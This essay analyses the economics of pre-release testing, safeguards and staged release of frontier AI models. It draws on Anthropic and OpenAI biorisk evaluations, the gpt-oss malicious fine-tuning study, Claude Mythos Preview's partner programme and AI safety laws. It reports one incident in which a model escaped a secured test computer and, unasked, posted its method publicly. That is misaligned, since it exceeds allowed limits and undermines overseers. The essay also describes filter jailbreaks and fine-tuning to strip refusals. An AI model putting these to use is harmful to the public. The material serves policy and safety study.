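Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, argued in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025) that such reports mostly fail to explain why their results show that a model is safe. One of the examples is OpenAI's o3, which matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI didn't explain why it thought the model still lacked dangerous capabilities.

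Stein-Perlman also called two of Anthropic's thresholds "absurd", including the one for the uplift trial. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out that with a control score of 25 per cent, the threshold ratio of 5 would require the other group to score 125 per cent. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw uplift of 0.8, has the same problem if it means the difference between the two groups' scores. Unless scores could exceed 100 per cent, the trial could rule out danger or leave the question open, but could not show that the model was dangerous.

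These criticisms are more serious for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without the extra protections, partly because it was less capable than Opus 4, but as Stein-Perlman notes, being less capable doesn't show that it lacked dangerous capabilities. Sonnet 4's uplift trial also used an earlier version that was probably weaker than the released one. The decision on Opus 4 needed much less evidence, because Anthropic only had to show that the question was still open.

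Ho and Berg come to a similar view. They don't think existing evaluations are strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But the results make the danger plausible, and they conclude that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that high thresholds are defensible because benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as remembering and learning over long periods. But the reader couldn't see why Anthropic would then treat Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently. Anthropic has a better excuse for withholding some details, since a detailed grading rubric might help an attacker. Ho and Berg accept this but doubt it explains why Anthropic left out harmless details such as the highest possible score.

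Anthropic defended its approach in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It accepted that written plans are an imperfect proxy for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill. In a small laboratory pilot in 2024, access to Claude made no measurable difference, but all eight participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that practical skill may be less of a barrier than many people think. A pilot with eight people following basic protocols is very weak evidence, and in the much larger trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with access to models were no better at completing the core sequence than those without.

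### What a third action does to the price

Suppose the developer in the illustrative base case can also release its model with safeguards. A safe model is worth $80 million with safeguards instead of $100 million, because they cost money and block some legitimate use. A dangerous model loses $100 million instead of $900 million. The table gives the payoffs in millions of dollars. The best action is worth 71, 88.4 and 26.7 in the last three columns, respectively.

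| Action | If safe | If dangerous | Expected, no test | Expected after a clean result | Expected after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 100 | −900 | 50 | 88.4 | −196.3 |
| Release with safeguards | 80 | −100 | 71 | 77.9 | 26.7 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a test, the developer should release with safeguards. After the base-case test, it should release without safeguards if the result is clean and with them if the test flags the model. The developer's expected payoff is then 0.865 × 88.4 + 0.135 × 26.7, or 80.1. The test raises the expected payoff by 9.1, compared with 26.5 when the developer had only two choices.

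The value also comes from a different result. With two choices, only a flag changed the decision. Now the developer would use safeguards anyway, so only a clean result changes it. If safeguards cost g on a safe model and save h on a dangerous one, the test is worth

(1 − p)(1 − f)g − p(1 − s)h = 17.1 − 8 = 9.1.

The first term is the saving from removing unnecessary safeguards. The second is the extra loss when the test clears a dangerous model and the developer removes safeguards the model needed.

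The test also costs more than before, because the developer now releases the model whatever the result and so always bears the cost of delay. At base-case rates, two weeks of delay and the running cost come to about 22, which leaves a net value of about −13. The test would be worth running only if it delayed release by less than about five and a half days. Even perfect information is now worth only 24, down from 45, while an eight-week laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues would cost 84 in delay alone.

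Skipping further testing before release can therefore be rational. The developer can also release with safeguards, continue testing, and remove the safeguards if the results are clean. This avoids the delay, so the test needs to be worth little more than its running cost of 1. Its value would be somewhat less than 9.1, because the developer would already have paid for the safeguards while waiting for the results. Anthropic kept this option open in May 2025, when it said it would continue to evaluate Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards.

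A third action can also make a test more valuable. At a prior of 0.4, a developer that can only release or withhold the model withholds it whatever the test shows, so the test is worth nothing. Without a test, a developer with safeguards would release the model with them, for an expected gain of 8, but it would withhold the model after a flag. The same test is now worth 27.2, well above its cost of about 14. Safeguards are a substitute for testing only when the developer would use them after any likely result or would gain little by dropping them.

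### Do the safeguards work?

This calculation is based on safeguards cutting the loss from 900 to 100. If they might fail, the developer still faces uncertainty, but about the safeguards instead of the model. In the illustration, the base-case test is worth its cost again if the chance of complete failure is above about 34 per cent. Above 52.5 per cent, an untested release has a higher expected payoff without safeguards than with them, because they cost more than they save on average.

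Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company tested these safeguards. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of the filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four of them got past the filters on all eight, and each took an estimated 33 hours or more. The filters on Opus 4 were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms, so Anthropic warns that they might be easier to defeat.

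Near-final filters blocked 99.7 per cent of about 10,000 attempts to use known tricks to get harmful answers. But those attempts were variations on only 25 biology questions, so they provided much less information than 10,000 independent trials would have.

Anthropic also ran an uplift trial of the safeguards. It split 24 novices into three equal groups and had them draft plans for acquiring a virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unprotected model, and the third had a protected model with a tool that used a known trick to get past the filters. The third group did no better than the internet-only group, even with an extra day, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better. This suggests the trick made the model much less useful. But with eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and other tricks may degrade the model's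 answers less.

Anthropic expected effective, publicly known ways around the filters to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If a dangerous model caused its usual harm only on those days, the illustrative loss of 900 would fall to between 90 and 180. This calculation is very rough. Anthropic assumes that an attacker needs help over weeks or months, so an occasional day of access may help little. But the protection is weaker against someone who needs only a few answers, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without filters.

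Testing the safeguards may be a better use of money than testing the model again. If there were a 30 per cent chance that the safeguards fail completely, the capability test would be worth 17.5 but cost 19.2. Learning for certain whether the safeguards work would be worth only 5.7, but the developer could do much of the testing before the new model was ready. Before launching Opus 4, for example, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the new filters on Claude Sonnet 3.7.

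### What safeguards cost legitimate users

The cost of 20 on a safe model is also a guess. If it were above about 35, the capability test would be worth running again, because a clean result would save the developer more.

Many of the harmless questions that the filters block are likely to come from biologists. When Anthropic retrained the filters to resist newly discovered tricks, the share of harmless questions they blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent on one set of difficult biology questions. Ordinary users ask few questions like these, and the company expected false alarms to affect only a narrow range of traffic. Some false alarms will still be hard to predict. For example, one user reported that the filters had ended a conversation about a fictional galactic empire, apparently because some of its inhabitants were genetically engineered.

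Anthropic reduces the burden of its safeguards on legitimate users by exempting some organisations after checking their legitimacy and security. This helps an established laboratory more than a student or an independent researcher. A developer that counts only lost sales will underestimate the burden, since a scientist who loses an hour to a blocked question may keep paying for the model.

### How developers have handled the question since

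Once the ASL-3 protections were in place, Anthropic had less reason to settle whether its next models needed them. It released an update, Opus 4.1, in August 2025, and the biology section of Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* is mostly about ruling out ASL-4.

Other developers made a similar change that summer. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined Anthropic in saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and in relying on safeguards to prevent misuse. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters were robust. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its filters, and xAI's model didn't refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent. When developers publish so little, outsiders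 can't tell whether the loss after safeguards is closer to 100 or to 900.

Competition could also weaken the precaution. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks at the time allowed them to lower their safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. This can make sense for one developer, because attackers could use the rival's model anyway, so the loss from its own release would be smaller. But one careless release could then lead several companies to relax their safeguards. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported in March that competitive pressure was intensifying.

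By July 2026, leaving the question open had become part of Anthropic's procedure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 applies the third version of the company's policy, which has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons. CB-2 covers replacing the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones.

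Anthropic still finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, so it treats Opus 5 as though it does and applies ASL-3 protections. It did the same with Sonnet 4.6, but released Sonnet 4 without those protections in 2025. The company now considers it "less consequential" to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary protections are already in place. It may also skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. OpenAI used the same reasoning when it skipped its third biology test in August.

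For the lower threshold, this is consistent with the calculation above. Proving that Opus 4 was safe would have let Anthropic remove the protections from that model, but it would have revealed little about the stronger models that followed within months. However, a developer that never settles the question can't learn how often it restricts safe models.

Developers still need to test for the higher threshold, because Anthropic designed the ASL-3 filters mainly to stop people with basic training. A developer whose model might exceed CB-2 would need stronger protections or a narrower release like that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic declined to release broadly, according to Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026). Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was below CB-2, partly because other evidence suggested it was weaker in this area than Claude Mythos 5. This comparison, like the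 one between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, is reassuring only if the stronger model is below the threshold.

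## Permanent and staged release: gpt-oss and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic could keep adjusting Claude Opus 4's safeguards after launch because it ran the model as a hosted service. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because anyone can download the model, train away its safeguards and keep a copy, whatever the developer later learns about it. A test is therefore more valuable before an open-weight release than before a hosted one.

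### How withdrawal changes the price

In the illustrative base case, releasing a dangerous model loses $900 million. Suppose the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it once danger appears, which cuts the loss to $300 million. The value of the base-case test, in millions of dollars, is then

0.05 × 0.8 × 300 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 100 = 2.5.

False alarms still cost 9.5, but each dangerous model that the test catches now saves only a third as much.

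| | Open weights | Hosted, with withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Release loss | 900 | 300 |
| Release threshold | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Expected payoff without the test | 50 | 80 |
| EVPI | 45 | 15 |
| EVSI | 26.5 | 2.5 |
| Net value of the two-week test | 7.3 | −16.7 |

The developer should therefore run the test before publishing the weights, but release the hosted model without it. Even a test that never erred would not justify delaying the hosted release by two weeks. The base-case test would be worth running if it delayed that release by no more than about a day, or if it ran alongside other work.

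A developer can also host a model first and publish the weights later, but it can't recall the weights once they are published. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published the largest version 264 days later. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the Chinese developer Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. That left little time to watch for harm before the weights were public.

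### Testing what an attacker could make of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, after postponing the release more than once. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but refusal rates are a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do with a model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated an attack, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They trained a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, then trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

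On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the expert baseline. A developer that tested only the released version would have missed an ability that an attacker could recover.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its "High" capability threshold. They also compared it with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models that attackers could already download.

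In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, often by a small margin, but it did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

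In hacking, the extra training made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The fine-tuned model mostly failed for general reasons, such as using its time poorly or stopping too soon, and more training on hacking exercises didn't fix these. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

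OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what attackers could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. The study's results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, but they weren't the only basis for the model's risk level.

The two comparisons inform different parts of the calculation. The comparison with o3 concerns the probability that gpt-oss is dangerous, and it is only as reliable as the judgement that o3 was not dangerous. Stein-Perlman had criticised OpenAI for failing to explain that judgement. OpenAI was already treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 may have been only slightly below that threshold.

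The comparison with other open-weight models affects the release loss, because the developer's release adds only the harm that attackers couldn't do without it. In the base case, once existing models account for more than about a fifth of the $900 million, the test no longer covers its cost, even before a permanent release. OpenAI probably underestimated this share, because it didn't fine-tune the rival models. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could still make open-weight models dangerous. A developer that counts only the harm each release adds could justify all of them.

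The team may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do, because it used simple tools and fairly small training sets. Attackers can keep improving their methods for as long as they have the weights, so thorough elicitation is more valuable before a permanent release. Spending $5 million instead of $1 million to run the base-case test, with no extra delay, would pay for itself if it raised sensitivity by about 9 percentage points. For a hosted model with a release loss of $300 million, it would have to raise sensitivity by about 27 points.

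### Claude Mythos Preview's restricted release

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview gave a much clearer result. In its April 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that the model solved all 35 challenges it attempted from a public hacking benchmark, succeeding on all ten tries at each. The benchmark could no longer measure the model's ability, so Anthropic relied more on tests with real software. With little human help, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

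In an earlier Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.6 exploited a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, using four distinct bugs, in a version of the exercise that left out some of the browser's defences. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. However, these simulations had no active defenders, and the model failed to find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

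Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, although its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this. It gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited their use of the model to cybersecurity work. Early partners included Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro. Anthropic monitored how they used the model but didn't block suspicious requests, because defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers.

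Once the evaluations had shown that the model was dangerous, Anthropic would have learned little by repeating them. It still needed to know how much harm a wider release would do, and whether defenders could reduce that harm before the release.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on the partner programme of the same name, gives some evidence from the first weeks. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91 per cent were real and that 62 per cent were of high or critical severity.

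Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Of 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, maintainers were known to have patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted 97 patched flaws out of 1,596 reported across all severities. These counts came early in the usual 90-day disclosure period and probably missed some patches, but they suggest that access to the model was no longer the main constraint on open-source defenders.

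Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic had withheld the details and asked people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience is evidence against this. It fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. But this wasn't a controlled comparison, and there is stronger evidence that Mythos was better at exploiting flaws.

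Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and gave its partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In May, Anthropic had said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such a release, but by 9 June it considered its own strong enough. An outside bug bounty had run for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, though AISI had made progress towards one. Anthropic therefore seems to have based the wider release mainly on its new safeguards, not on evidence that defenders had finished patching.

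### When withdrawal comes too late

Three days after the launch, Anthropic had to withdraw both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that it received an order on 12 June barring access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order.

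The recall shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, and that it can do so by mistake. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and shown how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government did lift the order on 30 June, and public access returned the next day.

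At the base-case rate of $1.5 million a day, an interruption of that length would cost about $28 million. A developer that counts on withdrawal should account for the chance of withdrawing a safe model. A 10 per cent chance would reduce the expected payoff from the illustrative hosted release by nearly $3 million.

Withdrawing a model also does not undo harm that has already happened. An attacker who has used the model to write an exploit keeps the exploit after the developer cuts off access, and the developer cannot recall stolen weights. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic had previously identified large-scale attempts to do this and warned that others could release the resulting models without safeguards.

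Suppose a timely withdrawal cuts the loss to $300 million, but a late one leaves it at $900 million. The two-week test is then worth its cost if the chance of withdrawing in time is below about 30 per cent. Monitoring affects this chance because a developer can't respond to misuse it hasn't noticed. For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

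### What a partner stage adds

Releasing a model to a small group first gives the developer information that tests may miss. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, before the company had outside partners and after a 24-hour review of the model's alignment. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents across the early versions. In one, a simulated user in a test told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Automated tests hadn't made clear how severe such behaviour was, because they imitated long sessions on networked computers poorly. Anthropic adjusted the model's training and saw no equally severe incidents from the final version.

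A partner stage also changes the payoffs, because defenders can fix flaws before attackers get the model. Suppose a two-week stage is as accurate as the base-case test, and that the defenders' preparations cut the later release loss from 900 to 300. Compared with an immediate release that the developer can't take back, the stage has these values, in millions of dollars:

| What the stage provides | Value before costs |
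|---|---|
| Information only | 26.5 |
| Preparation only | 30 |
| Both | 32.5 |

The two benefits overlap because catching a dangerous model prevents less loss once defenders have prepared for it. If their preparation cuts the loss below about 240, the developer should release the model even after a flag, so the information would have no value for this decision.

With both benefits, the stage is worth about 14 after the expected cost of delay, twice the net value of the test alone. This figure excludes any revenue from the partners and any harm if one of them misuses or leaks the model. The value of preparation also depends on the kind of danger. Defenders can patch many software flaws in two weeks, but they could do little in that time to prepare for a new biological weapon.

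### How long should defenders have the model first?

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, study the length of this head start with a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The developer chooses how many weeks defenders have a new model before attackers get it. It can also release the model to both at once, or to neither. Defenders and attackers then race to deal with the same software flaws.

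Each side can take one action a week. Attackers have to find a flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. Defenders have to find the flaw, then build, test and ship a patch, which users take another nine weeks to install fully. If an action succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues estimate weekly success rates of 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for building an exploit, so an attacker with the model needs about 7 weeks on average (1/0.31 + 1/0.26).

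Their estimates for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 imply these average times for a single flaw, leaving out the route through a published patch:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attackers have an exploit | Defenders ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

A better model speeds up both attackers and defenders, but attackers have fewer steps and still finish first. Defenders finish first on average only if they have the better model to themselves for long enough.

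The developer's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a fixed penalty for each week of waiting. When there are two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under an immediate public release to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates at random, some head start was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on which pair of models they compared.

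The length of the head start is much less certain. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks, and the game can't handle the thousands of flaws that Mythos Preview found. The success rates come from GPT-5.1, which Landolt and colleagues asked to play five kinds of security expert and estimate the rates from benchmark results. They had no public data on the cost of delay, so they chose a value at which the decision wasn't trivial. They say the result supports a head start but not a precise duration.

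The game also assumes that each side can see the other's progress, that attackers care only about causing damage, and that neither side gets a better model during the 48 weeks it covers. Landolt and colleagues argue that the first two assumptions don't undermine their result. Seeing attackers' progress makes defenders stronger in the game than they really are, so the benefit of a head start doesn't come from hiding information. Attackers who also had to weigh costs would attack less.

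A developer might not choose the head start that is best for society. In the base case, the release gain is equivalent to about 67 days on sale, so a developer that waited 168 days would lose all of it if the successor's date were fixed. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public got a model of the same class. The game has no equivalent of Fable 5's safeguards, so it can't show whether nine weeks was too short.

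### What attackers can get elsewhere

In the game, attackers can get the new capability only from the developer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* drops this assumption. In its welfare model, skilled attackers can steal an AI model, copy a hosted one or use a rival developer's, while defenders also look for substitutes. Withholding then gives attackers an advantage if they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

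In the model's illustrative baseline, attackers take 1.05 years on average to get the capability if the developer withholds it, and defenders take 1.43. After a year of withholding, 39 per cent of these attackers would still lack the capability, compared with 50 per cent of defenders, so an immediate release would give new access to a larger share of defenders than of attackers. Open release could still be worse overall, because it also helps less skilled attackers, who have few other ways to get the capability, and because the developer can't recall the weights if the harm is greater than expected.

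The model gives the probability that a selected group of defenders can put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

μ/(μ + λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With the baseline rates of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95 a year, Landolt and colleagues' 24-week head start would succeed about 58 per cent of the time, and a nine-week one about 33 per cent. If attackers needed only three months on average to find a substitute, a 24-week head start would succeed 37 per cent of the time, and an unlimited one 38 per cent.

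Attackers may not have to wait long for an open-weight model with similar capabilities. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 24-week head start would take up most or all of that time. The lag is only a rough guide to when attackers will catch up, because some may steal a model sooner and others may lack the computing power to run an open one.

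Defenders can also need open-weight models. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's models, hosted commercial models refused to analyse the real attack commands. Hugging Face's staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. Withholding such models can slow a defender's response, even if the defender can pay for a hosted one.

The best policy varies widely with the inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with default safeguards were best in 44 per cent, a head start for defenders in 31 per cent, permanently controlled access in 18 per cent, and open weights with few restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs and are not probabilities. With wider ranges, permanently controlled access was best in 32 per cent of combinations.

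Nobody has measured most of these inputs, including how quickly attackers find substitutes. A developer can more easily track how quickly defenders put protection in place. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends ending a head start when defenders reach milestones such as tested patches and protected systems. Anthropic's count of patched flaws is only a partial measure of that progress, because a patch protects only the users who install it.

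## Who bears the loss: testing duties and fines in New York, Illinois and the EU

When attackers use a model to exploit unpatched software, the software's users bear most of the harm, rather than the model's developer. The base case counts the whole $900 million release loss, regardless of who bears it. Suppose instead that the developer would bear only $90 million, through lost customers and legal claims, and others would bear the remaining $810 million. These figures and those in the examples below are illustrative, and amounts without a unit are in millions of dollars.

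The developer's own release threshold is now 100/190, or 0.53. A flag raises the probability of danger only to 0.296, so the developer releases the model anyway and the test is worth nothing to it. To society as a whole, the same test is still worth 26.5. In general, the test is worth 0.04 times the developer's own loss, minus the 9.5 it gives up on safe models:

| Loss the developer bears | Its choice after a flag | Value of the test to it | Net value to it |
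|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Release | 0 | −22 |
| 237.5 | Either | 0 | −19.2 or lower |
| 400 | Withhold | 6.5 | −12.7 |
| 717 | Withhold | 19.2 | 0 |
| 900 | Withhold | 26.5 | 7.3 |

The test is worth nothing to the developer unless the developer's own loss from the harm would exceed 237.5, and it covers its cost only if that loss would exceed about 717. A developer that bore three-quarters of the harm would therefore still skip a test that society should want. If the test ran alongside other work and cost only 1, the developer would buy it once its loss exceeded about 262.

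### What the three laws require

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. If the base-case loss of $900 million were all property damage, it would be just below the $1 billion threshold.

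The developer chooses its own tests and danger thresholds, but the framework has to describe the thresholds, how the developer assesses them, and how it uses the results to choose safeguards and decide whether to release the model. By release day, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Under *Section 1427* (New York State Senate, 2026), a developer can face these penalties if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident, or fails to follow its own framework.

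A bad test result is not on that list. A developer that reports one honestly can still release the model if its framework allows this. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because a developer can be fined for breaking specific promises but not for making vague ones, it has some reason to keep its framework vague.

The version New York first passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), went further. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required the developer to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could also have asked a court to order the developer to comply.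 The legislature replaced this text before it took effect.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has similar duties and the same maximum fines, but adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on what it finds. It gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act calls for an audit of the developer's compliance, so an auditor could find that the developer had fully followed its framework without the auditor running any tests on the model. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* nevertheless describes these as safety audits of frontier models.

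The EU's AI Act places a more direct duty on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious harm on a European scale. *Article 55* requires them to evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for developers with turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must find that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules, withheld or misstated information, refused a measure the Commission had requested, or denied it access to evaluate the model.

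| | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer test? | As its own framework provides | As its own framework provides | Yes, using state-of-the-art methods |
| Outside check | Developer describes its use of outside evaluators | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | Commission can evaluate the model |
| Must it act on a bad result? | Only as its framework provides | Only as its framework provides | Must mitigate systemic risk |
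| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The EU's duty to mitigate leaves room for judgement because Article 55 sets no test score at which a developer must withhold a model. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to keeping systemic risks "acceptable", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), on METR's website, allows release only when the developer deems the risk acceptable. A developer with a high tolerance for risk could meet that condition even after a worrying test result.

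The fines differ greatly in how much they could affect a release decision. After a flag and two weeks of delay, the developer that bears a loss of 90 still expects to gain about $23 million by releasing. A $3 million fine wouldn't deter it, even if its framework forbade the release and the fine was certain. The illustrative developer with revenue of $20 billion could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, which would be enough to deter the release if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above about 4 per cent.

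### Liability, reputation and market access

The two state laws don't let victims sue for violations, but they leave existing legal remedies intact. Suppose there is some probability that a court would make the developer pay the whole loss of 900, and that the developer would otherwise pay nothing. The test has value to the developer if that probability is above 26 per cent, and covers its cost if it is above 80 per cent. Proving that one model caused a particular attack may be difficult, and a developer can't pay more than it owns.

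*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. A developer without cover bears more of a moderate loss itself, so it has more reason to test. But victims of a very large loss are less likely to be fully compensated.

Even full liability may not be enough if the developer is too optimistic. If it put the prior at 0.005 instead of 0.05, it would estimate that the test avoids an expected loss of only 3.6, the same as for a developer that bears a tenth of the harm. It would again release after a flag. Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxes based on expected or actual harm generally fail for this reason. To set the right tax, the regulator would need to know the developer's private beliefs, and developers who disagree about the risk would need different taxes.

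Liability can also be too strong. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) compares it with approval and withdrawal rules and concludes that liability should be set aside where an activity brings large benefits to others, because it would discourage useful work. Where those benefits are small, liability can restrain excessive experimentation. A model that helps thousands of firms repair their software could count as an activity with large benefits to others, even if it also helps some attackers.

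A developer loses more from an accident if its reputation suffers and customers leave. The developer whose own loss starts at 90 would have to lose almost 150 more this way before the test had any private value. Published test summaries may help, because they let customers see that a developer released a model despite a warning.

Losing access to a market could matter more. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a refusal can lead to a fine. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The American order that shut down Claude Fable 5 in June shows that governments will use such powers. But even losing the entire release gain on one model would raise this developer's loss only from 90 to 190, still below 237.5. The threat would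 have to affect the developer's other products too before it changed the decision.

### When a developer would rather not know

Free information can't hurt a decision-maker who can ignore it, but a developer may be unable to ignore a recorded warning because it may have to disclose the result, or the result may be used in court.

Suppose the developer's own loss is 90 if it releases a dangerous model without testing it, but 500 if it releases one after a flag, because a court would conclude that it knew the danger. Its expected payoff falls from 90.5 without a test to 84.6 with one, because it has to withhold flagged models. The test is therefore worth −5.9 to the developer, before counting running costs or delay. The developer gives up 9.5 on safe models that the test flags by mistake and avoids only 3.6 of its own losses on dangerous ones.

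The test still helps everyone else, because the threat of a lawsuit makes the developer withhold flagged models, which reduces other people's expected loss by 32.4. But the developer must first decide whether to run the test at all.

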